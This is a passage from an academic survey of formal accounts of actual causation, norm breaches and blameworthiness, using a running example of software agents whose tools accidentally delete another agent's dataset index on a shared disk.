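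Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski built a definition of cause on this operation in 2018. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) restates it. The definition starts with a history of actions that ends with the outcome true. The action after which the outcome became true and stayed true to the end is called an achievement cause. Regressing the outcome through that action, and adding the requirement that the action was possible, gives a new condition. The earlier part of the history is then searched for the action that achieved this condition, and the process repeats until no such action is found.

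For the loss of the dataset, the first search finds sweep. Regressing the loss through sweep gives the condition "the dataset is already unusable, or the index is in the scratch folder", which tidy achieved. Regressing that condition through tidy gives one that was true from the start, so the search ends with tidy and sweep as the achievement causes.

This agrees with the NESS version, but the two methods can identify different causes, because regression follows a whole condition while the NESS version follows the literals that make it true. Suppose sweep empties two folders, *temp* and *scratch*. On Monday E moves the index into *temp*, on Tuesday C's tidy moves it from *temp* to *scratch*, and on Wednesday A sweeps. By regression, the condition for the loss is that the index is in either folder. E achieved this on Monday and it stayed true, so E and A are the achievement causes and C is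 not. In the NESS version, the causes are C and A rather than E, because the index was in *scratch* when it was deleted and C put it there.

Sarmiento and colleagues describe the same disagreement with an electric circuit in which three parallel switches can each connect a person to a voltage source. One switch is closed at the start, and somebody opens it just as somebody else closes another. When the current is switched on, Batusov and Soutchanski's definition still counts closing the first switch as an achievement cause of the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues find this unacceptable, since that switch was open when the person received the shock. They are right if the purpose is to give an exact account of what produced the shock. Batusov and Soutchanski's answer has some merit in the disk example, though, because E put B's file in danger and C only moved it from one dangerous place to another,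 so an investigator would want to identify both E and C.

### Background knowledge and loose times

In *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023) argue that causes are hard to define because models leave out too much common sense. Their language, W, strictly separates general laws from the particular story, called a scenario. Each law is a named causal mechanism that allows exceptions. The scenario lists the starting values, what agents deliberately did or refrained from doing, and what somebody observed.

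For Suzy and Billy's bottle, a single general mechanism covers both throws: a thrown rock breaks the bottle if the bottle is still whole just before the rock arrives. The scenario adds only that Suzy's rock arrived before Billy's, and leaves the times of the throws unspecified. The definition then counts Suzy's throw as the cause. If Billy's rock arrived first, one inequality in the scenario would change and the mechanism would stay the same.

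When logs are imperfect, investigators may know that A swept before D without knowing either time. W lets them use symbols for the times and state only their order. The mechanism for deletion requires the index to be in the folder just before a sweep, so A's sweep activates it and D's does not.

Static laws also fit into W, because a mechanism may refer to fluents at the same moment as its effect, though any actions it refers to must come earlier. "The dataset is unusable if the index is missing" is therefore an ordinary mechanism, and one could add an exception for software that keeps the index in memory.

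Gelfond and Balai's *Causal Analysis of Events Occurring in Trajectories of Dynamic Domains* sorts causes into those made up entirely of deliberate actions, those that contain at least one accidental action, and those that include an action from outside the agent's model of the world. C and A both chose to run their tools, so the scenario lists both actions as deliberate. This doesn't imply that C meant to harm B.

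Gelfond and Balai also allow a mechanism to fail on rare occasions. In their version of the firing squad example, a court orders an execution but the prisoner is later seen alive. According to the theory, either the captain never passed on the order or neither guard carried it out. Similarly, if C ran tidy and A ran sweep but the dataset still worked, investigators would get a short list of possible failures instead of the contradiction that strict laws would produce.

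### The backup that wasn't there

So far every cause has been something that an agent did. Now suppose programs automatically use a spare copy of the index if the original is missing. The dataset becomes unusable only if the index is gone and there is no copy, so the static law becomes "¬usable if ¬present and ¬copy". C runs tidy and A runs sweep as before. There are three ways in which the copy might be missing:

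- B could have made one but never did.
- The disk makes a copy every night, and E cancelled it before the first one.
- There was a copy, and E deleted it before C ran tidy.

| Account | B never made a copy | E cancelled the copying | E deleted the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | cause | cause |
| Berreby and colleagues | cause | no link to the loss | cause |
| Sarmiento and colleagues | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
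| Batusov and Soutchanski | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| LeBlanc | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

B's failure to make a copy is an omission. LeBlanc looks for causes among the events in the history, as do Batusov and Soutchanski, and "B did not make a copy" isn't one of those events. Sarmiento and colleagues can trace the loss back to the missing copy, because ¬*copy* is one of the conditions for the break. But ¬*copy* had been true since the record began, and they attribute such facts to artificial events that stand for everything earlier. On their account, then, the lack of a copy contributed to the loss, but nobody's conduct did.

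Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as events because, they argue, we are plainly to blame if we choose not to rescue a drowning child. An omission occurs when an agent could perform an action and doesn't. It leaves the state of the world unchanged, but it counts as causing the opposite of the action's effects. Making a copy would have made *copy* true, so B's omission counts as making it false, and the causal chain continues from there to the break.

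By the same reasoning, if A, C and D could also have copied the index, each of their omissions caused the loss. The but-for test gives the same answer. But it would be absurd to blame D for every file on the disk that D failed to copy. Someone has to specify whose job the copying was, because neither family of definitions contains that information. The language W can at least record whether B decided against making a copy or never considered it, since only the decision appears in the scenario as deliberately refraining.

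E's cancellation is a case of double prevention, because it prevented something that would have prevented the loss. Of the accounts in the table, only the but-for test connects it with the loss. E changed the schedule, which was a condition only of the copying, and the copying never took place. A method that traces back from the loss through the events that occurred will therefore miss E.

Berreby and colleagues come closest. By their definition E *prevents* the copying, because E removed one of its preconditions while the others held and the copying did not occur. But they let only "causes" form chains, and they leave the other combinations open because settling them would require taking a philosophical position. The outcome is odder if B was going to make the copy by hand and E took away B's access before B had a chance to make it. An agent can't omit what it is unable to do, so B's omission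 is no longer listed as a cause, and E is not listed in its place, even though E made B unable to act.

Batusov and Soutchanski's concept of a maintenance cause may also help. A maintenance cause protects an achieved effect from something that threatened to undo it. Here, the effect is that the disk had no copy. The nightly schedule threatened to undo that, and E removed the threat. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a "prevents" relation, which they think ethical reasoning needs.

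Treating the last two columns of the table differently is hard to defend. Whether E deletes a copy at five past midnight or cancels the copying at five to midnight, B has no copy in the morning because of E. The deletion counts as a cause and the cancellation doesn't, because only the deletion changed a fluent that the break depends on. This is the most serious weakness of tracing for assigning blame, since an agent that wants to free up space could easily do either.

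LeBlanc's definition misses even the deletion, because she takes an event's conditions from causal laws and executability conditions but not from static laws, and "no copy" appears only in a static law. The result can be worse if E deletes the copy after A's sweep, because the deletion then becomes the transition event. The deletion required a copy to exist, so the search for supporting events leads to whoever made the copy and leaves out tidy and sweep. Describing the outcome as "the index is gone and there is no copy" brings A back into the explanation, but an investigator who knows to describe it that way has already worked out much of what happened.

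### Counterfactuals within a history

Liu and Belle combine the two families by removing actions from a recorded history. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. First, the outcome must be true at the end of the stretch and stay true. Second, the remaining actions must not produce the outcome after one deletes the stretch and any later actions that its deletion makes impossible.

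For the shared disk, the stretch is tidy followed by A's sweep. It excludes D's later sweep because removing the stretch also removes tidy, and without tidy D's sweep would have nothing to destroy. This is partly luck, since if the index had been in the scratch folder from the start, D's sweep would have deleted it even without A's, and the stretch would have to include both sweeps. Liu and Belle accept such results and point out that Halpern's modified definition also combines competing events into one cause when the model ignores their order.

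The stretch includes E's cancellation, which seems to be an advantage over tracing, but it also includes everything else that happened before the sweep. If D renamed a photograph before C ran tidy, the renaming is part of the cause. Liu and Belle claim only that their account is simple, not that it is better than the others. They prove that the stretch contains all of Batusov and Soutchanski's achievement causes, so someone could use it to shorten a long log before tracing it in detail.

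### Chance and gradual change

Actions with several possible results cause fewer problems for tracing than for counterfactuals. Suppose tidy moves a file only sometimes. Once the log records that it moved the index, tracing can proceed as before. LeBlanc allows one set of laws and events to fit several trajectories and explains each one separately. Gelfond and Balai represent a coin toss as a random experiment with two possible outcomes, and observing heads rules out tails. But there may be no definite answer to whether the index would have survived if C had run tidy an hour later. Sarmiento and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

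Gradual change is harder to trace because tracing begins with the step at which the damage appeared. Suppose C starts a program that writes continuously to a log, and three hours later the disk is full and B's next write fails. No agent acted when the disk became full. In a language with automatic events, the modeller can let "disk full" occur when free space reaches zero and trace its conditions back to C. But this divides a continuous process into steps, and if several programs were writing at different speeds, tracing might single out the last one to write before the limit. Gelfond and Balai let an action's effects appear later than the action, which covers a fixed delay but not a rate that other agents keep changing.

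### Tracing compared with altering

Tracing has a clear advantage when the order of events matters. In the equations for the two sweeps, D's sweep deletes the index only if A's has not, so the order is built into the equations, and we would need new ones if D had swept first. Gelfond and colleagues make this criticism of structural models in general. In an action language, the laws stay the same and only the history changes, which saves investigators considerable work when one system has many accidents.

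Tracing also depends on the modeller's choices, even though it considers only what actually happened. Suppose A and D sweep at the same moment, and the deletion occurs when the index is in the folder and either A is emptying it or D is. Both are then causes under the definition by Sarmiento and colleagues. Now suppose the modeller rewrites the condition as "either A is emptying it, or D is and A is not". The deletion occurs in the same circumstances as before, but since A was emptying the folder, only the first alternative held, and D is no longer a cause. D's advocate cleared D in the same way with the variable *onlyD*, and no experiment on a test disk could show which wording is right. The remedy is again to describe agents in the same position in the same way.

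Counterfactual tests work better when something failed to happen, as with the cancelled backup and the missing lock. B wants to know who could have saved the dataset, and these tests come closer to answering that. But they identify too many such people, and they fail when another cause would have done the same damage anyway.

Berreby and colleagues' program uses both methods. It first traces the links, then tests each one by altering the agents' choices. One test is whether the outcome would still have occurred without the action, and another is whether the action made the outcome unavoidable. If there was no copy, A's sweep made the outcome unavoidable, because the deletion followed automatically. C's run of tidy did not, because B could still have moved the index back and A could still have chosen not to sweep.

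They apply these tests only to pairs of events that the trace has already linked. This saves computing time, but they never test E's cancellation. It would be safer to run the but-for test on every recorded action as well and look closely wherever the two methods disagree. If an action is in the trace but fails the but-for test, as A's sweep does when D is due to sweep later, something else was probably about to cause the same loss. An action that passes the test but is missing from the trace, such as E's cancellation, probably removed a safeguard.

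## Stating the norms and testing for a breach

Both kinds of causal analysis identify C and A as causes of B's loss, but neither shows who did wrong. To find out, investigators have to compare each agent's conduct with the norms of the shared disk, and those norms have to be as exact as the laws. "Don't move other agents' files without permission" isn't exact enough, because it doesn't specify who can give permission or whether running a tool that moves files counts as moving them.

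### Forbidding an act and forbidding a result

In *(C+)++*, Sergot (2004) extended C+ with statements that mark some states and transitions as not permitted. Sergot treats whether a system should also block them as a separate decision.

One of his examples is a republic that forbids a couple to have a second child. This law forbids a birth. It has no bearing on whether the child may be a citizen, since people can also become citizens by naturalisation. A different law forbids a state of affairs, since it says that no child of Adam and Eve may be a citizen. It also restricts births, because a child in this republic becomes a citizen at birth if either parent is one. Adam and Eve therefore may not have a child while either of them is a citizen.

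The norms of the disk can take either form:

```
not-permitted move if not agreed
not-permitted scratch
```

Here *agreed* means that B has agreed to the move, and *scratch* means, as before, that B's index is in the scratch folder. The norm on moving forbids the act of moving the index until B agrees. The norm on the folder forbids a result, so together with tidy's causal law it implies that C may not run tidy in *s*₀ even with B's agreement. It also covers any later tool that would put the index in that folder.

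A transition into a forbidden state should count as forbidden only if it starts in a permitted state. Otherwise, D would be in breach for renaming a photograph after tidy has run, because the disk is already in a forbidden state and stays in one.

A norm about results is broad, but an agent can be sure of complying with it only if it knows what its tools do. C knew it was running tidy but didn't know that tidy would move the index. For C, even "don't move other agents' files" is in practice a norm about a result, because the act C chose was "run tidy". Whether this ignorance excuses C depends on what it could have found out. C could have followed a norm such as "try a new tool on a copy of the disk first" without understanding the tool.

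B's agreement also needs a definition. Sergot distinguishes attempting an act that has legal or institutional effect from succeeding at it. If Jeremy, aged ten, offers to sell his father's car, he says all the right words, but they don't count as an offer because he has no power to make one. Similarly, a "go ahead" message should count as permission to move a file only if the sender owns the file. When Natalie approved Ash's reset of an email setup that belonged to Chris, she attempted to give permission and failed. Being allowed to make such an attempt is separate from having the power to succeed. Jeremy's father can forbid him to offer the car to anyone, even though the offer would be void.

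### When no agent's part was forbidden

Sergot's 2004 language does not represent agents explicitly. It marks whole transitions as permitted or forbidden, so if C runs tidy while D renames a photograph, the combined step is forbidden and D appears to have taken part in a breach. Sergot and Robert Craven later dealt with this in nC+, another extension of C+. It divides a joint transition into strands, one for each agent, and can mark each strand separately, so that only C's is forbidden in this case.

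The disk can reach a forbidden state even when every strand is permitted. Suppose B and D each keep a copy of the index. The norms require the disk to hold at least one copy at all times, and they allow an agent to delete its own copy while the other one exists. If B and D delete their copies in the same step, each deletion is permitted because the other copy existed when the step began, but no copy is left afterwards. Sergot has used the term "unwitting collective agency" for cases in which agents bring about something together without knowing it. Neither agent committed a breach here. The fault is in the norms, which make permission depend only on whether the other copy exists before the step, and not on what the other agent does during it. Making the agents delete one at a time would fix this.

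### Permissions, obligations and penalties

Norms can require actions as well as forbid them. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo's Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), published in 2008, covers both kinds. Its user adds a policy to an existing action description, and the policy determines which actions an agent is permitted, forbidden or obliged to take in each state. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) explains that a rule can be strict or can hold only "normally". A strict rule overrides any conflicting "normally" rule, and the policy writer can state which of two "normally" rules takes precedence.

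A policy can leave an action undecided in two ways. It may have no rule about the action, which is then neither explicitly permitted nor explicitly prohibited. Or it may have two conflicting "normally" rules and no preference between them. If agents may normally run any tool, and normally may not run tools that move other agents' files, one consistent reading of the policy permits C's run of tidy and another prohibits it. Tummala and Inclezan regard such conflicts as a drafting flaw and assume the policy has none. Investigators can't assume that, because they have to work with whatever norms applied to the disk.

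AOPL also lets a policy oblige an agent to do something it is not permitted to do. For example, C's operator might oblige it to run tidy whenever the disk is nearly full, while the disk's norms forbid it. C then breaks a rule whether or not it runs tidy, so we can only ask which breach is worse.

Tummala and Inclezan answer that question by attaching penalty points to rules. An agent incurs a rule's penalty at each time step when the rule applies and the agent breaks it, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory. They tested this on a self-driving car in a small simulated town. On one journey, the car can reach its destination quickly by passing a "Do not enter" sign and speeding on all four stretches of road. Each of these five breaches carries a penalty of 3 points.

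| Mode | Priority | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | time, then penalty | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | penalty, then time | 0 | 67 |

In non-emergency mode, the car takes a longer route, keeps to the speed limits and stops for a school bus.

A planner that only adds up points will break any rule if the gain is large enough. Tummala and Inclezan therefore exclude plans that break rules protecting pedestrians or school buses. On one journey, a car in emergency mode drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25, but it stops for people crossing the street. The car did not stop for them under an earlier planner, which looked only for the plan with the fewest steps.

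Penalties can also depend on how badly an agent breaks a rule. In Merhout and Inclezan (2026), *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, a program schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so assigning one nurse to a shift that needs three gives a penalty of 5 + (3 − 1) = 7. The penalty for giving a nurse days off that aren't consecutive is 3. AOPL's rules are about actions, whereas an understaffed shift is a result, so Merhout and Inclezan treat "staffing this shift with one nurse" as an action by the scheduler. This works because a single program makes the whole schedule, but it would not work for a disk that several agents have filled, because none of them filled it alone.

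They also use penalties to explain decisions. To explain why a nurse is working a certain shift, their program checks what would have happened if the nurse were not working it and reports any penalty that would have resulted. An investigator could check C's decision in the same way. If leaving the disk untidy would have broken no rule, C did not have to choose between two breaches.

The points are a poor measure of blame for a loss. C's penalty for moving the index is the same whether A deletes it an hour later or B puts it back in time. The same programs also list which agent broke which rule at which step, and this list is more useful to an investigator than the total.

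### Ownership that an agent has to infer

An agent can't apply norms about property unless it can tell what belongs to whom. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early attempt to deal with this, a robot that learned about ownership from the people around it. One of its rules was "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning that it should not throw away anything that has an owner. The robot stored the probability that each person owned each object. If it calculated a 75% chance that a wallet belonged to Alexis, the only person it knew of, it also calculated a 75% chance that throwing the wallet away was forbidden. It then kept the wallet if 75% was above a threshold set by the user.

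A single threshold seems unwise, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Keeping a worthless file in the scratch folder wastes a few kilobytes, while deleting B's index ruins a dataset. An agent emptying the folder should therefore keep a file even if there is only a small chance that somebody needs it.

The robot could also reason from a prohibition back to an owner. Suppose C assigns a 30% probability to a file having an owner, and then learns that it must not move the file. If ownership is the only reason for a prohibition, C can be certain that the file has an owner. But suppose there is also an independent 50% chance that some other rule protects the file. The prior probability of a prohibition is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the file has an owner rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%.

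Tan and colleagues stored individual permissions separately from general rules, so the robot could learn that it may handle all of Blake's things except one favourite pencil. Investigators need both kinds of record too, because B might have let C move its files in general but made an exception for the index. The robot's default was that anything no rule forbade was permitted. AOPL has no such default, which seems safer on a disk where new tools keep appearing.

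### Obligations that an action creates

An agent's own action can put it under an obligation that it didn't have before. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, give the example of an agent that unlocks a door and is then obliged to get it locked again. They define an obligation by means of a relation O between situations:

Oblg(φ, *s*) means that φ is true in every situation *s′* for which O(*s′*, *s*) holds.

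Roughly, these are the situations that are acceptable from the standpoint of *s*. Unlocking the door changes the relation so that the door is locked in all of them. Obligations then persist as ordinary facts do, so the agent remains obliged to get the door locked, whatever else it does, until something explicitly ends the obligation.

B might agree to let C move the index on condition that C puts it back. The move then breaks no norm but creates an obligation. If A empties the folder before C has put the index back, C can no longer meet the obligation, and it is unclear whether C is in breach. The door example sets no deadline, because the agent has to see to it that the door is locked in some later situation. C could likewise have claimed, at any time before A's sweep, that it was about to put the index back. B should have set a deadline, either a time or an event, such as "before anyone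 empties the folder".

### Four norms for the disk

Suppose the disk keeps its two original norms, on moving and deleting, and gains two more:

- **Moving:** no agent may move another agent's file without the owner's permission.
- **Deleting:** any agent may delete anything in the scratch folder.
- **Listing:** an agent must list the contents of the scratch folder before emptying it.
- **Indexes:** agents must keep indexes out of the scratch folder.

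The norms on moving, deleting and listing fit into AOPL. The norm on indexes forbids a state, so it needs a statement like Sergot's.

```
moving:    ¬permitted(move(X,F)) if owner(F,Y), X ≠ Y, ¬agreed(Y,X,F)
deleting:  normally permitted(sweep(X))
listing:   ¬permitted(sweep(X)) if ¬listed(X)
indexes:   not-permitted index(F) ∧ scratch(F)
```

"Normally" lets the listing norm override the general permission to delete. The fluent *listed(X)* becomes true when agent X lists the folder and must become false whenever a file enters it. Otherwise A could list the folder in the morning, C could move the index there at noon, and A could empty the folder in the afternoon without a breach.

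Suppose the log shows that C ran tidy without asking B, that tidy moved the index, and that A emptied the folder without listing it first. C moved B's file without B's agreement, so C broke the norm on moving. C also took the disk from a permitted state to one that the norm on indexes forbids. A broke the norm on listing. B broke no norm, because none requires an owner to lock its files.

A different reading of the norm on indexes would change this result. If it means that each owner must keep its own indexes out of the folder, B was in breach too, at least from when it could have noticed and undone the move. If it means that everyone must remove any index they find there, A and D may have been as well. As with the missing backup, a norm that gives the job to one agent solves the problem.

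### Whether the breach did the damage

C and A both breached the norms, and both their actions caused the loss, but it doesn't follow that both breaches caused it. We can test whether a breach caused the loss by replacing the agent's action with one that would have complied with the norms, leaving the other agents to act as they otherwise would, and applying the laws again.

| Agent | What it would have done | What would have happened |
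|---|---|---|
| C | run tidy but leave out B's index | A deletes only rubbish, and the dataset works |
| A | list the folder, recognise nothing, then empty it | the index is deleted, and the dataset is lost |

C's breach made a difference to the loss. A's breach, the failure to list the folder, made no difference if the list would have shown only things that A did not recognise as valuable, such as a small file with a meaningless name. The but-for test gave a different answer for A because it removed the whole sweep, which did cause the loss, and not just the failure to list the folder.

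The answer is less clear if the file was called "B-dataset-index". The listing norm only requires A to look, and the deleting norm then lets A delete whatever it has seen, so A could have complied with both and still destroyed the index. Investigators therefore have to predict what A would have done after seeing the list, perhaps from how it treated files with informative names in the past.

They also have to choose among several compliant actions, and an advocate will choose the most convenient one. C might argue that it could have complied by asking B, that B would have said yes, and that the index would have ended up in the scratch folder anyway. This would be a fair defence if the disk had only the norm on moving and B really would have agreed. It fails when all four norms apply, because the index is not allowed in the folder even with B's permission. A sensible default is to change the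 agent's conduct only as far as the norms require.

The test has the same weakness as the but-for test. If E was about to break the same norm by moving the index an hour after C, C's compliance would not have saved the dataset. Investigators can then suppose that several agents had complied and look for the smallest group whose compliance would have prevented the loss. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) describes a method of this kind by Gregor Gössler and others for faulty components. The method keeps a component's behaviour up to its first deviation and replaces the rest with correct behaviour. An early version missed some causes because it did not fully work out how the other components would have reacted.

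Datta and colleagues look for causes first and consider the norms afterwards. Each participant in a security protocol has a prescribed program, which they call its norm. In their example, a user who wants to log in to a server asks three notaries whether the server's encryption key is genuine. An adversary has substituted its own key, and all three notaries falsely vouch for it, though any two would have been enough to convince the user. The user sends the password, and the adversary gets into the account.

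To find the causes, they look for a smallest set of recorded actions that is enough for the break-in when dummy steps replace all the others. There are three such sets. Each contains actions of the adversary, the user, the server and two of the notaries. The norms then narrow this down:

- The user followed its prescribed program, so it is not to blame, although it is a cause.
- The server departed from its program by exchanging messages with somebody else, but everything it contributed to the break-in was also in its prescribed program. Datta and colleagues call it a "harmless deviant" and remove it too.
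- The adversary and the notaries remain.

This filter would not clear A. A's prescribed program is to list the folder and then empty it. To count as harmless, A's contribution to the loss would have to match the beginning of that program, but A's only contribution was emptying the folder. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss harmless deviants. It seems likely to miss many whose only fault was omitting a precaution, and for these the compliant-action test is better.

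They also require that no violation can occur if everybody follows the norms. The four norms meet this condition for tidy and sweep, because no index would ever be in the scratch folder. Without the norm on indexes, they would fail it. B could agree to the move without thinking, and A could list the folder and recognise nothing. The dataset would then be lost although everyone had complied, so B's complaint should be about the norms.

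A breach that did not cause the damage can still deserve a sanction. Datta and colleagues cite the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff did not replace a part. They suggest that the pilot might lose his licence for the breach, whereas somebody who caused a fatal crash might go to prison. Likewise, A's operator could reprimand A for not listing the folder without blaming it for the loss of the dataset.

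### Norms inside the definition of cause

So far, cause and breach have been separate questions. In Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), *Graded Causation and Defaults*, norms help determine what counts as a cause. The paper starts from the 2005 definition and adds a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean usual, or consistent with a moral, legal or institutional rule. Some pairs of situations may be impossible to compare.

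Halpern and Hitchcock use the term "witness" for an altered situation in which the outcome does not occur. They require a witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened, and they grade each cause by its most normal witness.

For C, the witness is a situation in which C does not run tidy and A sweeps as usual. This situation contains one fewer breach than what happened, so it is more normal, and C's run of tidy is a cause. For A, the witness is a situation in which C runs tidy and A does not sweep. If we set the listing norm aside and A empties the folder every afternoon, it would be unusual for A not to sweep, so the witness fails the requirement and A's sweep is not a cause. If A instead sweeps only on some days, its sweep is a cause, but C's action has a higher grade because the witness for C contains no breach.

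A case about spilled gasoline shows why lawyers might want such a ranking. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob drops a lit cigarette in it. The law traditionally counts Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. The fire needs both the gasoline and the cigarette in either version, so the equations are the same and can't explain the difference. The ranking can explain it because malice is further from normal than negligence. A situation with Anne's spill but without Bob's malicious act is more normal than one with his act but without her spill, so Bob's act has the better witness and the higher grade. If both were careless, neither witness is clearly better.

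The ranking also helps with omissions. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers in hot weather, and they die. Some philosophers say that omissions are never causes, and others say that they are. Sarah McGrath holds that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each view with a different ranking. On McGrath's view, if E was supposed to back up the index, E's failure to do so is a cause of the loss, but D's failure isn't, because nobody expected D to make a backup.

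Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that this makes causation subjective, dependent on values and context, and vague. They reply that the equations remain objective, and that the ranking doesn't change what would have happened under any intervention. They think judgments of actual cause serve mainly to assign responsibility after the event, so values belong in them. People who choose a ranking also have to defend it, as a lawyer would in court. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people more readily called an action a cause if it violated a policy. These results show that the definition fits ordinary judgment, but ordinary judgment may be biased. In other experiments they cite, people were more likely to say that someone had caused a bad outcome if they thought badly of that person.

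The reply is partly right, but there are practical reasons to keep the two questions separate. Suppose investigators later find an old message in which B agreed to the move. C's run of tidy is no longer abnormal, so its grade as a cause may change, even though the events on the disk are the same. A disputed norm would also affect the investigation twice, first when investigators look for causes and again when they look for breaches. And under a definition that doesn't count A's daily sweep as a cause of the loss, investigators could overlook that the operators could prevent the next accident by having sweep keep deleted files for a week. It is better to identify causes without norms, then use the ranking to choose which causes to mention and which omissions to take seriously.

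### Responsibility with the party that relied

In Promise Theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed for describing networks of independent machines, an agent can promise only its own behaviour and can't impose obligations on others. Other agents then decide whether to rely on the promise. Responsibility for an outcome therefore lies downstream, with the party that relied on another. In the shared-disk case, that party is B, who relied on other agents to leave an unlocked file alone and kept no backup.

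This view has some merit. B knew how much depended on the index, while C and A did not. B could have protected it with little effort and without anyone's cooperation. And if the agents belong to different firms, there may be no authority that can impose norms on all of them.

The obvious objection is that the view excuses C. Whoever suffers a loss has nearly always relied on somebody, so victims would be responsible for most of their losses, and agents would have little reason to be careful. A defender can answer that C isn't entirely excused if it promised to leave other agents' files alone, because it broke that promise and others will stop relying on it. But this deters C only if it needs their trust again, and an agent that runs only once does not. If C never promised anything, the defender has to say that B had no reason to rely on it. Protecting property on a shared disk would then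 require a great many promises. With 50 agents, each would need a promise from the other 49, or 2,450 promises in all, to get the protection that one norm on moving files provides.

The view also gives odd results when the relying party was careful. The user in Datta and colleagues' example did not trust the key it received and checked it with three notaries, all of whom lied. Under this view, the user would be responsible for the break-in because it relied on the notaries, even though it had taken the kind of precaution that Promise Theory recommends. B took no precaution, which may reduce what it can fairly claim from C, but C still had no right to move the file.

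## Judging an agent that did not understand its tool

C broke the norm on moving files, and B would still have a working dataset if C had complied. But C knew only that it was running a tool called tidy. How much blame C deserves depends on what it believed the tool would do and how easily it could have found out.

### Two descriptions of tidy

In an action language, leaving out a law does not express doubt about it. A description with no law by which tidy moves B's index implies that tidy is harmless, which is more than C knows. To represent C's ignorance, we need two candidate descriptions. They share the laws for sweep and for the dataset, and differ only on tidy:

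```
harmful description:   tidy causes scratch if present
harmless description:  (no law by which tidy moves the index)
```

Suppose C gives the harmful description a probability of 0.1, because a few of the cleaning tools it has come across do move other agents' files. C also doesn't know whether A will run sweep that day, and puts the chance at 0.8. If the two questions are independent, C faces four possibilities:

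| | A sweeps | A does not sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy moves the index | 0.08 (dataset lost) | 0.02 (safe) |
| Tidy leaves the index alone | 0.72 (safe) | 0.18 (safe) |

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern separates uncertainty about the situation, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, from uncertainty about how the world works, such as what side effects a drug has. One can treat both alike mathematically by encoding uncertainty about how the world works as uncertainty about the situation.

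The difference matters for blame because C would have to remedy the two kinds of ignorance in different ways. C could learn how tidy treats index files on any disk by reading the manual once. To learn whether A was going to sweep that afternoon, C would have to ask A, and ask again the next day. Sometimes C needs both kinds of knowledge. If C learns from the manual that tidy moves every small file that no program has opened for a month, C still has to look at the disk to discover that B's index is one of them. In a dry run, tidy would list the moves it would make without making them, and C could see the index on that list.

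Ignorance of a law also causes repeated damage. If the harmful description is true, it applies to every disk, so C can expect to ruin about 80 datasets by running tidy on 100 disks like this one. A mistake about what is on one disk usually affects only that disk.

### From belief to blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, as Halpern restates it, is the agent's expected degree of responsibility. The degree of responsibility is 0 if the action did not cause the outcome and 1 if the outcome depended directly on the action. We calculate it for each situation the agent considered possible and average the results, weighted by the agent's probabilities. For C, the degree of responsibility is 1 in the situation where the dataset is lost and 0 in the other three, so C's degree of blame is 0.08, the probability it gave to losing the dataset.

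C's degree of blame does not depend on what actually happened. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and none knows who has the live one. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. Only the marksman with the live bullet caused the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, C's degree of blame is 0.08 even if A never runs sweep. The measure evaluates C's decision, so investigators still have to establish separately whether C caused the loss.

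Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the agent did with what it could have done instead. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome φ, let δ be the amount by which *a* made φ more likely than *a′* would have, or zero if it didn't. They then reduce δ if the alternative was costly. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, his doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame him. The blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* is

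δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*,

where *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a constant greater than the cost of any action the agent could have taken. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters. The agent's blameworthiness for φ is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose a dry run costs C 10 units more than running tidy directly, *N* is 100, and C would leave the index out after seeing it on the list. The table also includes a version of C that has read a warning in the manual and gives the harmful description a probability of 0.9 rather than 1, because the manual may be out of date.

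| | C has not read the manual | C has read the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful description | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of loss if C runs tidy at once | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Chance of loss with a dry run | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction for cost | (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blameworthiness | **0.072** | **0.648** |

These figures assume that the dry run was C's best alternative. If C could have asked B at an extra cost of only 2, and B would have objected, C's blameworthiness without the manual would rise from 0.072 to 0.08 × 0.98, or about 0.078.

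Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. Lowering *N* from 100 to 20, for example, reduces C's blameworthiness without the manual to 0.04. A more serious weakness is that the formula omits the value of B's dataset. C is just as blameworthy for a given risk to a firm's only customer records as for the same risk to a list of old file names. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation, so investigators could choose a larger *N* when more is at stake, but most of the judgment would then lie in choosing *N*.

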